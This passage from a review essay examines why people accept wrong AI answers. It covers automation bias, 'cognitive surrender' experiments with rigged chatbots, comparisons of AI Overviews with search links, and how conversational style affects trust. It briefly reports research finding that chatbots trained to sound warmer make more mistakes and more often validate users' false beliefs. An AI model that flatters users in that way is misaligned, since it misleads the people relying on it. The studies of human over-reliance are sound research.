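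Users are slow to learn the error rate from experience. People who don't check find out only about the errors that cause them trouble, so the AI will seem more reliable than it is. Lijo calculates that even a careful user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind, and find no errors, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. By the same formula, 30 clean checks don't rule out an error rate of 9%. Companies also change their models while users are still checking, as Google did between Oumi's two rounds.

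Defenders of unchecked acceptance can reply that people don't need an exact error rate for each question, because they can adjust their habits to the topic and the tool. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), for example, teaches students to check every reference that a chatbot writes from memory, but only a quarter of the details that a research tool extracts directly from a paper. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, also recommends matching the amount of checking to the task and tool, but notes that this requires knowing where a tool is weak, "task by task".

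Broad topics may be too coarse a guide to which answers need checking. Xu and colleagues found that, excluding searches for live information such as weather and school closings, 86% to 95% of claims agreed with the cited pages in 18 of 19 topics. Health had the highest agreement, but the audit by Agnoli and colleagues suggests that people should still be careful with health answers. The two studies used different measures, and trending health searches are simpler than a patient's detailed question about their own case. In the Agnoli audit, Overviews earned 77% of the available points for accuracy and completeness on the simplest questions and 36% on the most complex, although the criteria for simple questions were also easier to meet. It might be better to check whenever the answer could depend on the user's own circumstances, such as their region, their insurance plan or the other drugs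 they take.

Users can also go by the stakes, which they often know better than the error rate. Popular Science reports that OpenAI encourages people who search with ChatGPT to focus on authoritative sources for important questions. In Lijo's model, it is safer to err toward checking when the stakes are high. In the example with the ten-hour mistake and a 9% error rate, someone who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is will check for about 20 seconds instead of 12 minutes, and lose an average of 33.5 minutes per task after accounting for missed errors. Someone who believes it is ten times less reliable will check for about 23 minutes but lose only 7 minutes on average, because the extra checking catches more errors.

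A person who accepts trivia unchecked and verifies answers where a mistake would have serious consequences can therefore do fairly well without knowing how often the AI is wrong. This approach still fails when a question looks like trivia but the answer matters. The opening date of a hunting season seems as minor as the opening year of a museum, and a person has to think about how they will use the date before they see that it needs checking.

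## The view that people hand their judgment over to the AI

A third view is that many users don't judge the AI's answer at all. The two earlier explanations assume that they do, either from poor clues or with good reason not to look closely. On this view, once an answer is available, these users stop working out their own, so they have nothing to compare it with. They would accept a clumsy answer almost as readily as a fluent one, and would miss errors they could have caught with a little thought.

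### Pilots, operators and their machines

This idea is older than chatbots. As automatic systems took over routine work in cockpits and control rooms, people were left to watch for failures, and psychologists found that they often did this badly. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying too much on automation "misuse". They called neglecting helpful automation "disuse", as when an operator switches off a useful alarm because it has often rung for nothing. For AI answers, misuse corresponds to over-reliance and disuse to under-reliance.

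Researchers describe two overlapping forms of misuse. Complacency means checking a machine too rarely, typically because it has worked well and other tasks need attention. Automation bias is the habit of following the machine instead of checking, and it can lead to errors of omission or commission. A pilot who overlooks a failing engine because the warning system gave no alert makes an error of omission. Shutting down a healthy engine because the system reported a fire, although the other instruments look normal, is an error of commission.

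AI answers can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. The hunter in Kodiak who acted on a wrong opening date made an error of commission. Someone who calls a nurse line that serves only another plan's patients makes something closer to an error of omission, because the chatbot didn't mention the restriction and the caller didn't check for one.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), traced both problems to how people divide their attention and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

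Operators relied too much on warning lights, which contain no prose. This is a good reason to doubt that smooth wording is the main cause of over-reliance. Fluency may still make over-reliance worse. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* suggests this for doctors who use AI, but only as a hypothesis.

### Intuition, deliberation and AI

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. A well-known puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. On the two-system account, it takes System 2 to notice the error.

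Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. In cognitive offloading, people keep thinking and use the AI to help, much as they might use a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they give the question little or no thought and adopt the AI's answer as their own. They never engage System 2, which might have caught a mistake. Shaw and Nave consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors of omission and commission.

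Shaw and Nave's theory inherits problems from the two-system account of thinking. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that critical assumptions of that account are poorly conceived, and Shaw and Nave themselves call the account simplistic. But their experiments are informative without it, because whether people stop thinking when an AI answer is available doesn't depend on how many systems the mind has.

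### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. They used reworded versions because many people know the originals. Participants typed in their solutions and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a chat window beside the puzzle. A hidden instruction, chosen at random for each puzzle, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification in both cases.

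The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Across all puzzles, including those on which they never opened the chat, their accuracy was 71.0% where the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong, so people with a faulty chatbot were less accurate than people without one.

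The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those who didn't. Their overall accuracy was only about 5 points higher, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from roughly 20 points to 26. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, which served as a baseline. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to make people deliberate less and rely more on the AI. The limit lowered accuracy, but people with it opened the chat slightly less often (49.9% of the time, versus 53.9%) and followed wrong answers about as often as those without it. Among people who used the chatbot once or not at all, accuracy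 fell from 51.5% without a limit to 34.0% with one, a larger drop than among frequent users. Correct chatbot answers offset much of the effect of the limit, and people who used the chatbot on at least two puzzles got 71.3% right under time pressure when it was correct.

In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. Some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct solution, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither rewards nor feedback.

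| Experiment and condition | Puzzles solved without AI | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Laboratory | 45.8% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: No time limit | 46.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: No rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

With rewards and feedback, people rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and followed slightly more of the right ones. Treating each rejection as a detection, people got much better at telling wrong answers from right ones (sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2) and became only a little more suspicious (the criterion fell from 1.0 to 0.8). These are rough estimates from pooled data, and people chose when to open the chat, so the two groups may have consulted it on different puzzles.

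This is the best evidence in the paper for the delegation view. The rewarded group's puzzles were no easier, and the chatbot's answers followed the same rules in both groups. The unrewarded group probably could have caught many more errors, but didn't make the effort.

In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. The average rating was 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it, and confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Even so, each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being correct.

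### Surrender or sensible delegation?

Someone who follows a wrong answer may have stopped thinking, or may have reasonably judged that the AI was likely to be right. The same problem came up in research on control rooms. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and Complacency* that missing a failure does not prove that an operator was complacent, because even an ideal operator can't watch every instrument all the time. Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is not inherently irrational and can be optimal when the AI is more accurate than the person.

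Participants had good reason to trust the chatbot. Suppose someone solves 46% of such puzzles and believes that ChatGPT gets 90% right, with its mistakes unrelated to theirs. They would expect the AI to be right and themselves wrong on about 49 puzzles in 100, and the reverse on about 5. When the two disagree, they would therefore expect siding with the AI to be the better choice more than nine times in ten. Greater confidence would also be reasonable. The case for deferring is even stronger for people who are bad at arithmetic, and CUHK Business School reports that the researchers Bar-Hillel and Attali argue these puzzles measure only mathematical ability.

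The unrewarded participants also had little to gain from checking, because a wrong solution lost them no money. Leaving aside the lottery, a check that always led to the right solution would earn rewarded participants 10 cents on average, since half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. At $12 an hour, that is half a minute's pay. A participant who needed two minutes to solve a puzzle could reasonably accept the chatbot's answer even after learning how unreliable it was.

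Shaw and Nave define surrender by what happens in a person's mind but count it by the final answer, so their scoring doesn't settle whether people handed over their judgment. When people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, 73.2% of their responses repeated its answer and counted as surrender. Another 19.7% rejected it and were correct, which counted as offloading, and 7.1% rejected it but were still wrong. Someone who thought hard and found the chatbot's justification convincing would count as having surrendered. The figures also exclude cases where someone copied a right answer without reading the justification.

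The figures also include people who would have made the same mistake unaided, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts most people. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did. In the first experiment, a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, averaged over all puzzles. If it affected only the 53% of puzzles on which people opened the chat, the loss on those was about 27 points. So although people followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they saw, the chatbot caused a net increase of only about 27 mistakes, which is still a large effect.

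Shaw and Nave designed the third experiment partly to separate surrender from well-founded trust. If people follow the AI because they think it is accurate, they should follow it less after learning that it makes mistakes. People did follow it less, but they still accepted 57.7% of its wrong answers, and Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender persists. However, the chatbot was set to be wrong on only about three puzzles per person, and people opened the chat on only some of those. The 57.7% also includes each person's first puzzle, before any feedback. A sensible person who began with high trust would not have lost all of it after so few errors. Because rewards and feedback were introduced together, the experiment also can't show which of them reduced over-reliance.

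In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what feedback does. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI. Depending on the group, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants got feedback after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded participants 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

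In these experiments, trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw that the AI was wrong. This is a sensible way to delegate if the initial trust was justified. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people were more likely to hand a decision to an AI when they believed it was accurate. Neither result shows that people examine individual answers, since they can choose a source for good reasons and then stop thinking about what it tells them.

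Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out another limitation of Shaw and Nave's experiments, which did not measure whether people declined to answer. Their own experiments on obscure film details used an AI that was nearly always wrong, and they argue that this rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But people can delegate sensibly to a tool they mistakenly believe is reliable, so participants' expectations matter as well as the AI's accuracy.

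### Would any answer do?

Shaw and Nave did not compare different wordings, so their experiments can't show that people surrender regardless of how an answer is written. The chatbot always gave a justification, and Shaw and Nave partly attribute the surrender to its fluent, confident style. Their account therefore overlaps with the view that the form of the answer hides errors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender.

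The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the form and source of advice both affect whether people follow it. A conversation with the AI was substantially more persuasive than a bare statement that the AI had chosen a particular option. People also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% of the time, compared with 65%). If people followed advice merely because an answer was available, these differences should have been small. However, everyone had answered the questions before getting advice, so the experiments show how easily an AI can talk people out of a judgment but not whether they would have formed one if the AI had answered first.

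*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) disputes the view that people stop evaluating what they read. On its account, readers automatically and quickly check every message, weighing its source and how well it fits with what they know. Fluency and confidence are useful clues with human speakers, who risk their reputations when they are confidently wrong. An AI can produce the same clues without that risk, so readers still check its answers but misjudge them.

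Shaw and Nave's first experiment fits this account fairly well. Participants rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones, so they weren't copying blindly. In the other two experiments, the gap between the two rates was only about 6 to 8 points for people with no time limit, rewards or feedback, so any checking they did caught little.

The strongest version of the delegation view also doesn't easily explain why people didn't use the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used it once or not at all, and their accuracy was not measurably different from that of people without AI. They kept using their own reasoning even though an answer was one click away. Users can't choose whether to see an AI Overview in the same way, because it appears unasked.

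Delegation may also build up over time, which an experiment with seven puzzles can't show. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who felt unprepared, left decisions to AI and then came to depend on it more. Some students never gave up their judgment, and others regained it after the course staff relaxed deadlines and taught them how to work with AI. Because the staff made both changes and the study relies on students' own accounts, it can't establish whether the extra time or the training helped students regain their judgment.

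## Do people miss more errors with AI answers than with search links?

People accept many wrong AI answers, but they also believe false things they read on web pages. In experiments comparing the two, people using AI mostly did at least as well as people using search links when the AI was right, and much worse when it was wrong.

### A wrong figure for cargo space

Spatharioti and colleagues ran one of these comparisons in the spring of 2023. They asked 90 people to imagine running a city delivery service and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length, so it could carry more packages and still be easy to park. Some participants looked up the figures with a link-based search engine. The others used a tool that answered in prose without sources and was built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

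On the first four pairs, people chose correctly about 92% of the time with links and 95% with AI, which is not a significant difference. Everyone then got the same fifth pair, which included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The instructions defined cargo space as the space with the rear seats folded down, but GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's smaller figure, with the seats up. This made the 4Runner seem to have less cargo space than the other SUV, when it actually had more. On this pair, 93% of people with links chose correctly, compared with 47% of people with AI.

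AI users averaged 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 for link users. AI users also liked the experience better (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1). Both groups gave their results similarly high reliability ratings, although many of the AI users had just seen a wrong figure.

The 47% understates how readily people accepted the error. The tool gave a wrong answer to only 27 of its 51 users, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got accurate answers and all chose the right one. The miss rate among people shown the error was 100%, though with so few people the true rate for an error like this could be nearer 90%.

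Whether people saw the error depended on what they typed. Thirty people sent a single query. Most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer tended to reword it. Eleven people sent four or more queries, enough to ask for each measurement of each car separately, and the tool gave all of them accurate figures. The model has less to mix up when a question asks for one measurement than when it requires four measurements and two divisions. These eleven people never had to catch the error because they didn't see it, and none of the 27 people who did see it asked again about either car.

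This doesn't necessarily mean that links make people better at spotting errors, for two reasons. First, the AI users had no links to check, and the tool always gave the same response to the same query. Second, Spatharioti and colleagues chose the fifth pair because GPT-3.5 got it wrong, and there was no reason to expect the same error on web pages. The search engine often led people to comparison pages that listed both measurements for both cars, so most link users probably never encountered the error that the AI users missed.

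### A wrong summary above the links

A newer experiment gave the AI users links as well. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, asked each of 261 people one medical question, such as whether traction (a pulling treatment) helps low back pain. The right answers came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of medical trials. One group used an ordinary search engine with ten links per page. Another used the same engine with an AI Overview at the top of the page, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers had instructed to answer the question wrongly.

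When people saw only links, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who also saw the wrong Overview above the links. The two groups were about equally confident, at 5.3 out of 7. Since both groups had the links, the 23-point difference is the harm from adding a wrong summary.

One possible reason is that the Overview discouraged people from reading further. In the links group, 85% of people opened at least one result, compared with 64% in the Overview group. Across the whole experiment, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, and the others 40%. But even if opening a result caused the whole 22-point difference, a 21-point drop in the share of people opening one would lower accuracy by only about 5 points, so most of the harm must have had another cause. Some people probably opened a page and still followed the Overview, though click counts don't show how carefully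 they read.

People did not follow the Overview on every question. When asked whether melatonin helps with jet lag, only 9 of 85 people answered wrongly, although about 56 of the 85 were in groups whose Overview was set to say, incorrectly, that it doesn't. One of these groups also had a chatbot that coached people in checking sources. On the other two questions, where the right answer was no and the Overview was set to say yes, only 42% and 33% of people were right.

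The search results may explain part of this contrast. In the links group, about 40% of the short extracts under the links contained only a yes and 19% only a no, so a false yes usually had more support on the page than a false no. Many people may also have heard that melatonin helps, although they rated themselves less familiar with it than with traction. Either way, a wrong AI answer caused more errors when nothing else contradicted it.

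### When people skip the source

Checking a video takes longer than checking a page of text. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered 8,253 questions about short YouTube videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One question was what the thieves dropped as they left the Louvre (a diadem that had belonged to Empress Eugénie). Each answer was in one segment of one video, and no video lasted more than five minutes.

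One group had only the videos, while two others also had a chatbot, built on Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed the videos. For one of the chatbot groups, the chatbot was helpful in the first two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. People in that group who had not watched the relevant segment got only about 20% of the third-round questions right.

The chatbot caused only some of those mistakes. In the group with only videos, people who hadn't watched the segment still got about half of the questions right, perhaps by guessing or by using other parts of the videos or what they already knew. So out of every 100 answers from people who hadn't watched the segment, the chatbot turned roughly 30 from right to wrong, and about 50 would have been wrong without it. When people had watched the segment, the deceptive chatbot lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points.

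The chatbot also made people less likely to watch the relevant segment of the video. When they had no chatbot, people answered about a quarter of the questions without having seen that segment. With the deceptive chatbot, this rose to 45% for videos under a minute and 60% for longer ones.

Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group, but a few people became suspicious. For shorter videos, people asked the AI and then checked the video on 7.9% of questions with the helpful chatbot and 15.7% with the deceptive one. For longer videos, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. Most people had no obvious reason for suspicion, because the chatbot had answered reliably for two rounds. Møller and colleagues say their results reflect this earlier trust and may not apply to an assistant that was deceptive from the start.

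The helpful chatbot raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who had not watched the segment, about as much as the deceptive one lowered it. At those rates, someone who won't watch the video gains from asking the chatbot as long as fewer than about half of its answers are wrong. That supports the view that accepting answers unchecked is often reasonable. However, the comparison group had the original videos instead of search results, so the experiment can't show whether links would have served people better.

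People can also believe they are checking an answer when they are only asking the same AI again. In Khodakov's *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, 28 people searched with either the chatbot Grok 4.3 or the search engine DuckDuckGo. Some chatbot users asked "are you sure" or told it "do not hallucinate", and several of them never opened another website. In the first task, chatbot users visited an average of 1.6 different websites, compared with 8.5 for search engine users. The experiment can't show which tool led to fewer mistakes, because nobody gave more than one correct answer in total, but chatbot users were still more satisfied with their searches.

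### How equal averages can hide unequal miss rates

In many comparisons, people using AI answers and people using search links are about equally accurate overall. But Irons and colleagues found that groups with similar accuracy can still differ in how many errors they miss.

The clearest example is from the summer of 2023, though it is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims, half of them false, came from a collection that people had written to fool one another. One group read ChatGPT's verdict on each claim with a short explanation, another read the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program found in Wikipedia, and a third saw only the claim.

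ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Si and colleagues separated those claims from the rest and calculated how often each group was right:

| | ChatGPT explanation | Wikipedia passages | Claim only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 74% | 73% | 59% |
| Claims that ChatGPT got right | 87% | 79% | 61% |
| Claims that ChatGPT got wrong | 35% | 54% | 49% |

People took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages (first row). But people with the explanation accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts (last row). People with the passages, who never saw the verdicts, reached the same wrong conclusion on 46% of those claims.

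Explanations added 8 points on the claims that ChatGPT got right and cost 19 points on those it got wrong. If $q$ is the share of verdicts that are wrong, the overall advantage of the explanation in percentage points is

$$8(1-q) - 19q = 8 - 27q.$$

With 22% of verdicts wrong, this gives the explanation an advantage of about 2 points, close to the measured difference of 1. The advantage disappears when about 30% are wrong. If only 9% were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation would be ahead by almost 6 points, but its readers would still accept 65% of the wrong verdicts. People can therefore make fewer mistakes overall with AI and still miss more of its errors.

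Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell whether ChatGPT is right (sensitivity) from how strongly they lean towards siding with it (the criterion). If we count every judgment that goes against ChatGPT's verdict as a rejection, even if the person never saw that verdict, sensitivity is about 0.7 with explanations and 0.9 with passages, and the criterion is about 0.8 and 0.4. By this rough measure, the explanations made people side with ChatGPT more often whether it was right or wrong, and made them only slightly worse at telling the two cases apart. With 16 people in each group, though, the difference in sensitivity could easily be chance.

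All the passages came from Wikipedia, so seeing the names of different publishers could not have helped readers. This is evidence that missing publisher names don't fully explain over-reliance. People who believed a wrong verdict often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so would trust ChatGPT. The first reason fits the view that the form of an answer hides errors. The second could mean that people were trusting ChatGPT sensibly or giving up their own judgment.

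People who rejected a wrong verdict often did so because the explanation contradicted itself, a clue that is missing when a wrong answer is consistent. One claim was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. A participant noticed that the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

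Showing people both the explanation and the passages did not give them the advantages of each. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. They spent slightly longer on each claim than the passages-only group, so they apparently read the passages. The result resembles what Bink and colleagues found when a wrong Overview appeared above links, but the groups here were too small to establish the difference.

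Newer experiments have also found similar averages for chatbots and search engines. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people use either a search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini to research a debated question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many new arguments they could list or how well they reasoned about their own position. Chatbot users spent more time on the task. Møller and colleagues describe two earlier studies of political questions in which people learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the web. None of these averages measures how many errors people missed.

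A similar average can also result when users don't get the right answers a model could give. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Some participants used a chatbot, while a control group used any source they liked. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the AI models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Over-reliance can't explain most of this gap, because people who gave the models the full scenario and accepted the answer would have done far better. Bean and colleagues attribute the gap to the interaction between the users and the models.

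The same problem occurs outside medicine. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked for live events using a chat tool, ordinary search filters or both. People with only chat took longer and did worse than people with only filters, while people with both did about as well as those with only filters. Filters show users what kinds of events exist, but people with a blank chat window had to guess what was in the catalog, and their results depended on those guesses.

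### Search results mislead people too

In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, a third of the people given only search links answered their medical question wrongly. Searching can even make people more likely to believe something false. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) showed people recent news articles that professional fact-checkers had also judged, and asked whether the articles were true. In the first of five experiments, encouraging people to search online raised the share who believed false articles from about 30% to 36%.

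In the second experiment, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was about the same when people searched three to six months after the articles came out, so it cannot be due only to fact-checks not having appeared yet.

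Searching also raised belief in true articles. In the first experiment, belief rose by 7 points for true articles and 6 for false ones, which looks more like a general increase in belief than better judgment of which articles were true. In the three experiments where people had already judged the article once, searching raised belief in false articles by about 7 points and in true ones by only 2 to 5, so if anything, those people got slightly worse at telling true from false.

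In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to see which results Google returned. Only people whose results included low-quality news sites were more likely to believe false articles than the control group, who didn't search. People weren't randomly assigned to see particular results, because their own search terms affected what they saw.

With both search engines and AI, rewording a question sometimes kept people from seeing an error at all, although rewording isn't verification. One false article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable news outlets were unlikely to use. Of the searches that included "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable source, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". People who pasted in the headline or web address of a false article got at least one unreliable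 site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. With GPT-3.5, people who pasted in the question about the SUVs were also more likely to get a wrong answer.

Aslett and colleagues compared searching with not searching, so their experiments don't show whether an AI tool would have misled people less. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested the tools without users. Compared with the search engines, the AI summaries on search pages more often failed to challenge false narratives, but the chatbots did not. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the false narratives, while Microsoft Bing's summaries did not. Whether someone sees a falsehood can therefore depend as much on the product as on whether it uses AI.

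The choice of questions also makes the evidence hard to compare. Spatharioti and colleagues chose a question that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, which favored links. Aslett and colleagues tested false news stories, for which search results are more likely to include unreliable sites. A fairer test would use questions selected without regard to which tool fails on them, and would measure how often each tool shows people something false and how often they believe it. Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews at random during people's own searches, and a similar experiment could supply ordinary questions. Researchers would still have to establish the right answer to each one.

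People could miss a larger share of errors with AI answers than with search links and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose that, over 100 questions, an AI tool gives 5 false answers and people believe 80% of them, while links lead people to a false claim on 15 questions and they believe 40% of those claims. The AI users would believe 4 falsehoods and the link users 6. If the AI tool gave 10 false answers instead, its users would believe 8.

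Yazan and colleagues warn against assuming that web search is always better. Some of their participants consulted ordinary websites for every question and favored those results over the chatbot's answer, which the researchers regard as under-reliance on the chatbot. When participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones.

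## Does the style of an answer make its errors harder to notice?

People tend to find a wrong answer more believable when a chatbot delivers it conversationally. The evidence that style also makes them worse at telling wrong answers from right ones is weaker, and an experiment on polite wording suggests the opposite.

Researchers isolate the effect of style by keeping the facts of an answer fixed and changing only how the chatbot presents them. *Mind the Style* (2026), which uses a navigation task, notes that relatively few studies have isolated a chatbot's tone this way while scoring people's performance objectively.

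Holding the facts constant when comparing styles matters because style and accuracy can change together in real chatbots. The Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researcher Franziska Sofia Hafner explains why friendly chatbots make more mistakes* reports that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. A warm chatbot could therefore mislead people more often just because it makes more mistakes, even if each mistake were as easy to notice as before.

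Many experiments on style measure only how credible people find an answer. But a tone that makes false answers seem more credible may do the same for true ones. To measure how well people notice errors, researchers have to show them both right and wrong answers in each style.

### A chatty health assistant

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, varied how conversational a chatbot was while it gave false health information. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and each person sent it one question from a list. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy for treating cancer. People trusted the chatbot more when it was highly conversational.

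Liao and Sundar explain this through the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. This belief normally makes people trust machines somewhat less. In their account, a chatty reply keeps this belief from coming to mind, so people trust the machine more.

The effect is better established than the explanation. In an earlier conference abstract about an experiment with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar attributed the extra trust to a different shortcut, the sense that the chatbot is a social presence. It is also unclear why someone who stops thinking of a chatbot as unfeeling should become more willing to believe a claim about chemotherapy. Perhaps people who feel they are talking to someone also assume that their conversation partner knows the subject.

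The experiment also tested ways to prompt people to check answers. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to click it before continuing, while the rest could ignore it. A last group had neither the icon nor the button. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, nearly half of those who could ignore the button clicked it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button.

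Half is high compared with ordinary searches, where Pew found that people clicked a source cited in an AI summary on 1% of visits. But participants had only one answer to check, and they believed they were testing a new product. People who chose to check may also have been more suspicious to begin with, so we can't attribute all of their lower trust to the button. The group that had to click is a fairer test because it includes people who would not have checked on their own.

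This experiment measured credibility and not detection, because the chatbot's information was always false.

### The same text as an article, a chat or a voice

Two studies that tested both accurate and inaccurate information suggest that a conversational format can make people worse at telling true from false, at least when they rate credibility.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people four short health texts, two true and two false. One false text promoted drinking urine as a therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each person saw all four texts in the same format, either as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. People generally rated the true texts more credible than the false ones, but the false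 texts seemed more credible as a ChatGPT conversation or forum post than as an article.

The forum result suggests that the effect doesn't require the AI label. A forum post and a chatbot's reply both look like someone talking to you, whereas an article doesn't. But the result may depend partly on the topics, since there were only two false texts.

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested more people and also tried to find out why format matters. In two experiments, 1,222 participants in total received information on several general-knowledge topics. Some read it as a static encyclopedia entry, some watched a chatbot type it out, and others heard a voice assistant speak it. For half the topics, the researchers added factual errors or contradictory statements.

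In both experiments, people distinguished accurate from inaccurate information less well when they heard it than when they read it as static text. This is unsurprising, since a listener can't return to a sentence that seems odd. The typed chatbot is a closer test of style because its readers saw the same words as the encyclopedia readers. They did significantly worse in the second experiment but not in the first, so the effect of a typed, conversational format is either small or unreliable.

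Whether the assistant had a familiar name, such as ChatGPT or Alexa, made no significant difference. Ease of understanding doesn't explain the results well either. People found the typed answers about as easy to take in as the static text (5.95 and 5.97 out of 7 in the first experiment). They found the spoken answers harder to follow than both, yet rated them as more credible than the static text. If people believed answers mainly because they were easy to follow, they should have found the spoken ones least convincing.

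In the first experiment, participants did have a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being with the typed chatbot (3.7 out of 7) than with the encyclopedia (2.5). This fits Shah and Bender's argument that people treat a chatbot's answer as a turn in a conversation and expect it to be truthful. However, participants gave these ratings after judging all the texts, so finding the information convincing might have led them to feel that something intelligent had produced it. They also only watched or listened, and asked no questions of their own.

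An older experiment seems to contradict these findings. In July 2023, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues showed 606 people four texts on topics such as Canada and the Academy Awards, either in ChatGPT's interface, in Wikipedia's or as plain text. People rated the texts as equally competent, trustworthy, clear and engaging in all three formats (*Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, 2023).

But Huschens and colleagues planted no errors, and they found no major mistakes when they checked the AI-written texts. So their experiment can't show whether people notice errors less often in one interface than in another. If a conversational format matters mainly when something is wrong, as the health texts suggest, it would have little effect when the texts contain no errors. The texts also weren't very conversational even in ChatGPT's interface, since each was a short encyclopedia-style entry in all three versions.

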